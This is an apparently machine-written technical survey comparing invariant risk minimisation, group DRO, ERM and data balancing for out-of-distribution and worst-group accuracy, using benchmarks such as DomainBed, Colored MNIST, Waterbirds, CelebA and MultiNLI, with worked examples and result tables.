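Most of IRM's deficit under training-domain validation comes from DomainNet, the largest dataset, with 345 classes. In the published version, IRM scores 33.9% on it and ERM 40.9%. Without DomainNet, the averages are nearly equal, at 70.6% for IRM and 70.9% for ERM. IRM's standard error on DomainNet is 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM, so some of its searches probably found no good setting. V-REx, the variant that penalises differences in loss, has the same penalty range and scores 33.6%. Group DRO scores 33.3% with a much smaller standard error, so a badly chosen penalty cannot be the only cause of the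 low scores.

In the published version, no method beats ERM's average by more than one point under training-domain validation or oracle selection. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, has the highest average under both rules, at 67.5% and 69.2% respectively. Under leave-one-domain-out, CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points (65.0% to 63.2%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no improvement over ERM is statistically significant. Changing the network made a bigger difference than changing the method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average from 62.8% to 66.6%.

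These near ties arise partly because most of the methods behave like ERM at some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out. If ERM is the best choice on a dataset, a well-tuned IRM should match it, apart from the added difficulty of searching over more hyperparameters.

### Is DomainBed a fair test of IRM?

IRM is meant to remove features whose relation to the label changes between environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note in the first version of their DomainBed paper that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets built to have such features. In the other six, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they should be labelled. Ahuja and colleagues' theory predicts no clear advantage for either IRM or ERM in that case, if the training data cover every kind of input. DomainBed's average is therefore good evidence against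 IRM as a general replacement for ERM, but weak evidence about how well IRM deals with spurious correlations.

*OoD-Bench* (Ye and colleagues, 2022) measures this distinction by separating diversity shift, where the test data have features that the training data lack, from correlation shift, where the features are familiar but their relation to the label has changed. PACS has mostly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST has mostly correlation shift. Methods that did well on one kind of shift often helped little on the other, so a method's average score over both depends on how many datasets of each kind the benchmark includes.

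*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different complaint, that recognising cartoons with a classifier trained on photographs has no practical use. It collects shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or satellite images from later years. Standard training lost accuracy under these shifts, but IRM, group DRO and CORAL did no better on most of the datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes from DomainBed and WILDS that model selection, data coverage and equal tuning budgets can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

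Pretraining also complicates the comparison. A network pretrained on ImageNet may already have seen pictures and labels similar to those in the "new" environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that relying more on pretrained weights, and less on the training data, can raise accuracy in the test environment in many common settings. A method may therefore score well because it changes the pretrained network very little. The paper recommends starting from random weights or from weights learned without labels.

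The problem is worse for models trained on data from across the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that such data cover so many styles that they may include the test environment. A good score is then weak evidence that the model can handle anything unfamiliar.

### Where IRM does better: variations on Colored MNIST

Choe and colleagues changed Colored MNIST in several ways while keeping the training settings largely fixed. Their results are the best case for IRMv1, because they started from settings known to work when the colours reverse. The results also show fairly precisely what the method needs.

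**Differences between environments.** Unlike Zheng and Teng, Choe and colleagues held colour's average reliability at 80% and varied only the gap in its reliability between the two training environments. IRMv1 did better than ERM whenever there was a gap, and better than guessing once the gap reached five percentage points. Its test accuracy rose steadily as the gap grew, towards the 70.6% achieved by a network trained on grey images.

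**A slightly unstable core feature.** In another version, the share of flipped labels differed between the training environments, so the digit predicted the label better in one than in the other. IRMv1 still worked when the difference was small, scoring 70.4% with a five-point difference and 66.2% with none. With a ten-point difference, which matched the difference in colour's reliability, its accuracy was close to 50%. With larger differences, it fell towards ERM's level. IRMv1 seems to rely on whichever feature is more stable, so it helps only if the core feature varies less between environments than the spurious one does.

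IRMv1 scored 68% to 70% with two to ten training environments spread over the same range of colour reliability. Its lead over ERM shrank with more classes, from 67.6% against 19.6% with two classes to 58.6% against 39.2% with ten. Choe and colleagues suspect that the penalty works less well when it sums squared gradients over many outputs.

Experiments on Colored MNIST often compute each update from very large batches or the whole training set. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that small batches improved IRM and several of its variants. This finding is useful but does not explain the 10% in DomainBed, where the random search for the MNIST datasets already included batch sizes from 8 to 512.

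They also criticise testing in a single environment, which can give a false impression of invariance, and recommend testing in several. This is easy on Colored MNIST because a fixed classifier's accuracy on new images is a linear function of how often colour agrees with the label. Its accuracy at two well-separated points therefore determines its accuracy at all others. A classifier that ignores colour is equally accurate at both points, while one that scores highly at only one may be using colour in a way that happens to suit that environment.

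### Why label noise matters

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, argue that the flipped labels in Colored MNIST help explain why IRM beats ERM there but not on real data.

A large network trained for long enough fits every training label, including the wrong ones. It has to memorise the exceptions to whatever rule it learns, which takes larger weights, and gradient descent tends to produce smaller ones. On the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, a rule based on the digit leaves 25% of the examples to memorise, while a rule based on colour leaves only 15%. With clean labels, the digit rule would leave none. Label noise therefore makes ERM less likely to rely on the core feature.

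According to Qiao and Low's analysis, this happens with finite data even where a model trained on unlimited data would rely on the core feature. Methods such as IRM are less likely to fit the wrong labels, and on synthetic data this reduced their reliance on the spurious feature. On real benchmarks, however, greater robustness to label noise did not reliably make them more accurate than ERM. Qiao and Low suggest that spurious correlations may harm ERM less in practice than in the synthetic examples.

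We can check the argument against three of Choe and colleagues' experiments, in which colour predicts the correct label for only 10% of test examples.

| Version | Colour right in training | Digit right | ERM | IRMv1 | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 75% | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Noisy labels, weaker colour | 60% | 75% | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Clean labels | 85% | 100% | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

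The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because the digit is 15 points more reliable than colour in both. In the version with noisy labels, the digit is twice as likely to be right as the colour when the two disagree. The best classifier on the training distribution always follows the digit, so with unlimited data ERM should reach 75% in the test, but it reached only 61.6%. Its training accuracy was 81.5%, above the 75% ceiling, so it must have memorised some wrong labels. Qiao and Low describe this kind of failure, and IRMv1 avoided it completely.

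With clean labels, ERM still lost about five points to colour, but IRMv1 lost about seven, even though it trained for 20 times as many steps as usual. Choe and colleagues suggest that the digit predicted the label so reliably that the differences in colour between the environments had become too small to exploit. The form of IRMv1's penalty may also contribute, since it gives little signal once the network fits nearly all the labels.

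One pair of experiments with mostly fixed settings is not conclusive, and a different λ might change the order in the last row. But the pattern agrees with DomainBed's results. People can label most photographs of dogs or chairs with few mistakes, so such photographs are closer to the last row than to the first.

### From invented to natural correlations

IRM's advantage also shrinks in language tasks as the data become more realistic. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. They used artificial sentences with an artificial bias, then real sentences with an artificial bias, and finally real sentences with the biases already in them.

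In the realistic settings, the models had trouble learning complex features to replace the bias, and IRM improved only slightly on ERM. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for models trained on data from several sources, gives the same summary of the study. The size of IRM's benefit depended on the amount of data, how common the bias was and how strongly it predicted the label. A user would rarely know the last two in advance.

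This result is harder to explain by clean labels or unfamiliar images alone. In MultiNLI, for instance, negation words do correlate with the label in the way IRM should correct for. But a model that stops relying on them has to learn what the sentences mean, and penalising the shortcut does not make that easier. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, a small network can learn to use digit shape instead of colour within a few hundred steps.

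### Recent comparisons

Since 2025, papers have mostly used IRM as one baseline among many. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), which uses pairs of visual explanations to regularise image classifiers, includes ERM and IRMv1 among its baselines.

Invariance may help calibration more than accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* cites a 2024 study by Yoshida and Naganuma in which the information-bottleneck version of IRM had consistent calibration across data sources. This result fits the theory, because a model that is overconfident in one hospital and underconfident in another would incur IRMv1's penalty.

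Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, still defends invariance as a goal but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". He gives two reasons. First, a single label carries so little information that many different mechanisms can explain the same labels. Second, the exact IRM problem is so hard to solve that researchers have had to use approximations such as IRMv1. These reasons plausibly explain the results on natural data, but not the 10% on Colored MNIST. There, the approximation did find networks that read the digit, but they were rejected in validation on the training environments.

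## How does group distributionally robust optimisation work?

Group DRO trains a model to minimise its loss on the group where that loss is highest. During training, it raises the weight of groups with a high loss. This reweighting makes little difference in a large network unless strong regularisation or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example. The result also depends on how the user defines the groups.

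### The worst-group objective

ERM trains a model for test data with the same mix of groups as the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation instead takes a set of distributions that the test data might follow and minimises the highest expected loss over that set. If the set contains every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, it may include implausible ones, and the model may then be optimised for a worst case that is unlikely to occur.

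Sagawa and colleagues use prior knowledge of the spurious feature to choose a narrower set. They divide the training data into m groups and allow every mixture of those groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the loss on the worst group. The problem therefore reduces to

minimise max_g R_g(f) over f

where R_g(f) is the average loss of model f on the training examples in group g. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model does not need one. Others had already used group DRO for changes in the mix of labels or data sources. The objective also turns up as a special case of wider frameworks, most recently in Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*.

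### One training step

An earlier algorithm trained on the group with the highest average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version changes the emphasis gradually. It gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Measure the loss L_g on a few examples from each group.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η controls how fast the weights change.
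3. Divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with the gradient of Σ_g q_g L_g.

(The published pseudocode handles one randomly chosen group at a time, but the principle is the same.) Here is one update for Waterbirds with invented losses, equal starting weights and η = 1:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | After step 2 | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.120 |
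| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.197 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.238 | 0.537 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.337 | 0.146 |

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but now have more than half the weight. Each of these 56 images counts about 280 times as much as an image of a landbird on land. If the losses stayed the same, the next update would raise the group's weight to 0.79. In practice its loss should fall, and the other groups' weights then start to catch up. The weights settle only when every group that still has any weight has the same loss.

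For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the model's worst-group loss and the lowest possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. Their bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups. The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. The method's running time is within 5% of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

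### Why a perfect fit removes the effect

If a network has zero loss on every training example, its average loss and worst-group loss are both zero. The network is then optimal for both ERM and group DRO, and no choice of group weights produces a gradient that would change it.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an image network (ResNet-50) on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. When trained to convergence with default settings, models using either standard training or group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on the worst group in the training data, but much lower accuracy on the worst group in the test data. Group DRO minimises the worst group's training loss, so it cannot directly correct a failure that appears only on new examples.

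Sagawa and colleagues then tried two ways to stop the networks from fitting every training example. One was a stronger penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other was early stopping. They trained the image networks for one pass through the data, instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA, and BERT for three passes instead of 20. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

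| Benchmark | Setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Default | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
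| MultiNLI | Default | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

A regularised network cannot fit every training example. Under ERM, the errors fall mostly on the rare groups, because they barely affect the average loss. Group DRO keeps training accuracy high on these groups, and regularisation helps that accuracy carry over to the test data. Average test accuracy was at most 2.8 percentage points lower than with ERM in the same setting. Strong weight penalties did not help BERT, so on MultiNLI the gain came from early stopping alone.

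Comparing group DRO with ERM row by row exaggerates group DRO's benefit on the image datasets, because regularisation greatly lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. Comparing each method's best row instead gives group DRO a lead of 26.0 points on Waterbirds, 47.2 on CelebA and 11.7 on MultiNLI. These leads also depend on how well ERM was tuned, and later work found much stronger ERM baselines.

With default settings on Waterbirds, group DRO scored 16.9 points above ERM, which is an exception to the paper's claim that group DRO doesn't help without extra regularisation. A classifier's loss never reaches exactly zero in finite time, so the group weights probably still had some influence there.

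### The same result in theory

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for any method that reweights training examples, including group DRO. The simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Fitting every example exactly means solving one equation per example, and giving an example more weight only multiplies its equation by a constant, which doesn't change the solutions.

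There are many solutions, but each gradient step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, such steps can reach only one solution from a given starting point. All the methods that reduce the training error to zero therefore end at the same model. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a model with 784 parameters. ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

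The result extends to very wide neural networks trained with squared error. A weight penalty makes little difference in these networks if it is too weak to raise the training loss noticeably. If the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin, whatever the weights. Zhai and colleagues point to another loss that falls off more slowly for confident predictions, and with that loss the weights still affect the final classifier.

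The paper's title claims more than its theorems show, because the theorems assume linear or extremely wide models and very long training. They do not cover early stopping, which worked on all three of Sagawa and colleagues' benchmarks.

Practitioners also have to choose the amount of regularisation, which requires validation examples from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues built their Waterbirds validation set to contain enough of these examples. Delzer and Bender used small validation sets with the same strong spurious correlation as the training data, as a medical project might have. They found that the shortage of rare-group examples made tuning unreliable.

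### Adjusting for group size

Small groups are easier to overfit, even in a regularised network. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's loss:

minimise max_g [ R_g(f) + C/√n_g ] over f

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a constant that the user tunes. On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best on the validation data. This setting adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups therefore count as equal when the smaller one's training loss is 0.23 lower.

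The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7% on Waterbirds and barely changed on CelebA. At C = 4, the adjustment overcorrected on Waterbirds, helping the small groups but harming the large ones.

The added term does not depend on the model, so it changes only the group weights and would have no effect in ERM. It can't replace regularisation, because extra weight on a group that the network already fits perfectly produces no gradient.

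### Why fixed weights may not be enough

A simpler alternative is to choose the weights once, usually so that every group counts equally. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO by drawing training examples from each group equally often. They searched over the strength of the weight penalty and the stopping point for all three methods, and gave group DRO a limited search over C as well. These are the worst-group test accuracies, with standard errors:

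| Benchmark | ERM | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% ± 1.9 | 88.0% ± 1.3 | 91.4% ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8% ± 3.7 | 83.3% ± 2.8 | 88.9% ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% ± 1.6 | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 77.7% ± 1.4 |

On the two image datasets, equal weights achieved most of the gain, and group DRO's remaining lead is small relative to the errors. On MultiNLI, equal weights did no better than ERM, while group DRO gained 11 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal weighting overemphasised the rare group there. Some groups are easier to fit than others, and group DRO can reduce a group's weight once its loss is low.

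Could a better set of fixed weights match group DRO? If the loss is convex, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some weighting has the group DRO solution among its minimisers. For non-convex losses they give a counterexample with two data points. A simplified version has three candidate models:

| Model | Loss on first point | Loss on second point | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
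| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If each point is its own group, group DRO chooses C. If the first point instead has a fixed weight w and the second has 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. Either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, so A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. This could not happen in a convex problem, because a model halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, lower than C's 0.6.

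The counterexample shows that suitable weights may not exist, but it doesn't establish that this was the problem on MultiNLI. Equal weights may have been a poor choice, and another fixed set might have worked. But a good set is hard to find in advance because the right weights depend on the solution. The theory also compares exact minimisers, which gradient descent may not reach when training a real network.

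### The choice of groups decides the outcome

Colored MNIST shows how much group DRO depends on how the groups are defined. If each training environment is a group, colour is more accurate than digit shape in both groups. If each combination of label and colour is a group, a classifier that uses only colour is always right in two groups and always wrong in the other two, while one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in all four.

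| How the groups are formed | Worst-group accuracy, colour only | Worst-group accuracy, shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Two environments | 80% | 75% |
| Four pairs of label and colour | 0% | 75% |

When the groups are environments, group DRO trains a model that relies on colour. It does little more than train on the first environment. The best model for that environment has a lower loss in the second, where colour is more reliable, so the first remains the worst group and eventually receives all the weight. This explains why group DRO scores 10% under training-domain validation in DomainBed, which also uses environments as groups.

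When each group is a pair of label and colour, no model can have higher worst-group accuracy than one that uses only shape. If the four groups are weighted equally, colour doesn't help predict the label, so no classifier can average more than 75% accuracy, and its accuracy on its worst group can't exceed its average.

An experiment with this second kind of grouping agrees closely. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% for group DRO on a version of Colored MNIST, compared with 30.9% for ERM. Group DRO's average accuracy was 73.5%, almost the same as its worst-group accuracy, as one would expect from a model that ignores colour. But unlike IRM, group DRO was given colour labels, so this result does not show that it is better at discovering which feature is spurious.

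### Interpolation and extrapolation

The two groupings also clarify an argument by Arjovsky and colleagues. They argue that robust optimisation cannot discover invariance because it amounts to training on a weighted average of the environments' losses. They call this interpolating between the training environments, whereas IRM aims to extrapolate beyond them.

In any mixture of the two Colored MNIST training environments, colour predicts the label correctly between 80% and 90% of the time. The test environment, where it does so 10% of the time, is far outside this range. If the groups are instead the four pairs of label and colour, their mixtures can make colour correct anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Group DRO still only interpolates between groups, but the mixtures now include the test environment.

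Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give another example where the worst training environment is a poor guide. They compare the error rates of three fixed classifiers in two training environments and a new one:

| Features used | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the label and an unstable clue | 1% | 4% | 49% |
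| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The first classifier has the lowest worst-case error over the two training environments, so minimising that error selects it, even though it is little better than guessing in the new environment. The classifier that uses only causes is equally accurate in all three environments, but the third classifier is much more accurate in each of them. Jalaldoust and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case error over every new environment that a causal diagram allows. This covers shifts beyond mixtures of the training data, but the user has to supply the diagram.

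Arjovsky and colleagues also mention that a noisy environment can dominate training under the worst-case objective, because its loss is high whatever the model does. One remedy is to subtract a baseline from each environment's loss, such as the variance of the label in that environment. Group DRO can have the same problem. In Waterbirds, the mislabelled landbirds in the smallest group may lead it to give that group too much weight.

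### Imperfect groups

The groups do not have to match the spurious feature exactly. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the "male" attribute with "wearing lipstick" and added four distractor attributes (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). Combining these with hair colour gave 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so a less relevant substitute would probably not have worked as well.

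Group DRO can also perform poorly when there are many groups, especially if data are scarce. *OccamNets*, a 2022 paper on networks that favour simple explanations, reports that group DRO was less accurate than ERM on two image datasets, Biased MNIST and BAR. Lower learning rates and stronger weight penalties did not solve the problem. The paper attributes it to the large number of groups in Biased MNIST and the small training set in BAR. CelebA has over 160,000 training images, which may be why 64 groups were manageable there.

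### Why a larger model can make things worse

A larger network usually has better average accuracy, but it can also fit the rare groups by memorising them. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) examines the effect of making networks much larger than they need to be to fit all the training data. On CelebA, with extra weight on the rare groups, worst-group error rose from 25.6% in a small network to over 60% in large ones.

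The explanation resembles Qiao and Low's account of label noise. A large model can learn the core feature and memorise the examples where that feature is unclear, or learn the spurious feature and memorise the examples where it misleads. Training tends to produce the solution that requires less memorisation.

In Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has to memorise only 5% of the training images. If the bird were hard to identify in 10% of them, a model that relied on the bird would have to memorise twice as many. A small model can't memorise either set, so when the rare groups get extra weight, it does better by relying on the bird.

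The study found that the problem gets worse when the majority group is large, which leaves few exceptions to memorise, and when the spurious feature has little noise relative to the core feature. Simulations and a theoretical analysis of a linear model support this account.

Removing majority examples can work when extra weight on the minority fails. Extra weight does not change which models fit the data perfectly, but *Contextures* (2025) notes in its discussion of reweighting that deleting examples does change the solution. With fewer majority examples, relying on the spurious feature does less to reduce how much the model must memorise.

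Smaller models aren't necessarily safer. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size of several image and language networks trained with plain ERM, without group labels. Increasing model size never lowered worst-group accuracy and sometimes raised it. Among pretrained networks, larger ones consistently did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

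The two findings are compatible. Without extra weight on the rare groups, training favours fitting the majority even in a small model, so worst-group accuracy is already poor and a larger model can't reduce it much. In the 2020 study, larger models did worse because they lost the benefit of reweighting. Pham and colleagues recommend using a larger pretrained model when group labels are unavailable.

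## Does worst-group training beat well-tuned standard training or balanced data?

Group DRO still beats ERM on the standard worst-group benchmarks, but most of its original lead on the image datasets disappeared once researchers tuned ERM more thoroughly. Balancing the groups does about as well as group DRO on three of the four benchmarks, but group DRO leads by more than eight points on the fourth, MultiNLI.

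The claim that group labels help, whatever a method does with them, is easy to confuse with the claim that minimising the worst group's loss helps more than simpler uses of the same labels. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### How the ERM baseline moved

Standard training (ERM) had a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds in Sagawa and colleagues' search over training settings. The 2021 paper that introduced Just Train Twice reported 72.6% for ERM, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with it a year later. All three minimised the average loss, so the rise came from tuning and model selection.

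Sagawa and colleagues varied the weight penalty and the stopping point. Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size, then kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. Their five best ERM settings on Waterbirds scored between 79.4% and 85.6%, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky combination. Those settings used batches of four images on average, while the five best on CelebA all used batches of 128 and a strong weight penalty, so no single change explains the higher scores on both datasets.

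The better baseline shrank group DRO's lead on both image datasets but hardly changed it on MultiNLI:

| Benchmark | ERM, 2019 | ERM, 2022 | Group DRO, 2019 | Group DRO, 2022 | Lead, 2019 | Lead, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 85.5% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 27.7 | 1.6 |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 79.7% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 41.1 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 67.6% | 77.7% | 78.0% | 11.3 | 10.4 |

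The 2022 comparison may be slightly unfair to group DRO on Waterbirds, because the settings Idrissi and colleagues list do not include the adjustment for group size, which added 5.9 points there in 2019.

Some recent papers still use old group DRO results. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, copies its Waterbirds and CelebA figures from Sagawa and colleagues instead of retraining. A gap between copied and new results can reflect different tuning as much as different methods.

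### Group DRO against balanced data

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 settings and ran each one five times, for a total of 7,000 training runs. Two of the methods balance the groups. Group subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Group reweighting keeps all the data but samples from every group equally often. Class reweighting samples equally often from every class instead, so it needs no group labels in training.

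These are the worst-group test accuracies, with standard deviations:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 3.7 | 61.3% ± 2.0 | 67.6% ± 1.2 | 73.5% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% ± 0.7 | 82.9% ± 2.2 | 67.5% ± 0.6 | 68.0% ± 1.9 | 76.2% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% ± 1.6 | 84.3% ± 1.8 | 72.0% ± 1.9 | 69.6% ± 1.0 | 78.4% |
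| Group subsampling | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 85.6% ± 2.3 | 71.8% ± 1.4 | 68.9% ± 0.8 | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 86.9% ± 1.1 | 69.9% ± 1.2 | 78.0% ± 0.7 | 80.5% |

On average, group subsampling gains 5.3 points over ERM, and group DRO gains another 1.7. That extra gain comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, while group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%. Class reweighting averages 78.8% on those three, compared with 75.5% for ERM, so it achieves more than half of group reweighting's gain without using group labels in training.

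A significance test was consistent with these results. Among the three methods that train with group labels, Idrissi and colleagues found a significant difference only on MultiNLI.

Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI is probably real, since Sagawa and colleagues also found it well ahead of equal group weights there. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, so a model already has to learn other features to do well. Removing the mild correlation helps a little, but discarding data cancels that benefit. They think group DRO's more flexible weights avoid this.

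The amount of discarded data can't fully explain why subsampling works less well on MultiNLI than on CelebA. Subsampling keeps 9,126 of MultiNLI's 206,175 pairs, or 4.4%, but it works well on CelebA while keeping only 3.4% of the data. Learning to judge whether one sentence entails another probably takes many more examples than learning to recognise blond hair.

### Where the group labels matter most

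Every method in the table, including ERM, used group labels in the validation set. Idrissi and colleagues also selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. In a separate test, they kept the labelled validation set but considered only models with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping. Subtracting the losses they report gives these averages over the four datasets:

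| Method | Full tuning | No group labels in validation | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

ERM with group labels only in the validation set scores 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for group DRO with group labels only in the training set. If someone can label only one of the two sets, the validation set is the better choice, and it is usually smaller too.

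Group subsampling depends least on regularisation, losing only 1.5 points. This fits the theory of Zhai and colleagues, because subsampling removes examples instead of reweighting them. Subsampling is also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO. For these reasons Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

### Why throwing data away can help

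A model's worst-group error can fall when it trains on less than 5% of the available data. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, trace the effect to the tails of the data distribution. They study linear classifiers that separate the training classes with the widest possible margin, which logistic regression converges to on separable data.

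In the simplest case, two classes lie on a line and the boundary is halfway between the two closest examples from opposite classes, so its position depends only on those two examples. Suppose both classes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The majority class has 10,000 examples and a mean of −4, and the minority class has 100 examples and a mean of 4.

The most extreme of 10,000 Gaussian examples typically lies about 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.3 for the most extreme of 100. The majority class therefore reaches further towards the middle and pushes the boundary to about 0.7. There, the boundary misclassifies roughly one in 2,100 minority examples, compared with one in 32,000 of either class if it were at zero. Discarding 9,900 majority examples makes the two extremes similar and moves the boundary back to zero on average, although it still varies from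 sample to sample.

If the classes are uniformly distributed, they have sharp edges and no tails. Extra examples barely widen the range the majority class covers, so subsampling has little to correct. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that ERM can even outperform subsampling in this case.

When the groups within each class differ in size, the tails of their distributions tilt the decision boundary instead of shifting it. Under certain conditions, standard training (ERM) converges to a classifier that uses the spurious feature as if the minority groups were absent, and subsampling gives a lower worst-group error than ERM. If the distributions have no tails, ERM converges to the classifier that uses only the core feature.

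The conditions are quite strict, because the extremes of the majority and minority groups must differ by more than the distance between the spurious feature's two means. With 10,000 Gaussian examples in the majority group and 100 in the minority, the extremes differ by only about 1.4 standard deviations, so the result covers spurious features whose two values overlap heavily. Land and water backgrounds are probably easier to tell apart than that. However, Chaudhuri and colleagues found tails when they plotted the leading features of a network trained on Waterbirds, so the mechanism may contribute, though they present it only as a possible part of the explanation.

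### How balancing can fail during training

Oversampling rare examples shows the network the same few images repeatedly, and a network that trains for long enough can memorise them. With group reweighting on Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times in one pass through the data.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained networks with class balancing until the training loss was close to zero, without early stopping. When they sampled the rarer class more often, or gave it more weight in the loss, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments eventually fell to about the level reached without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the rare group within the rare class, such as blond men in CelebA. Well-chosen early stopping seemed to prevent the drop, but choosing the stopping point well may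 require group labels.

Discarding data from the larger class avoided the collapse, but it can also shrink a rare group within that class. In CelebA, the larger class is people without blond hair, and it contains similar numbers of men and women. Cutting it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the larger class is landbirds, which include a rare group, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of these, and worst-group accuracy fell. Group subsampling also leaves 56, but it cuts the common groups to the same size.

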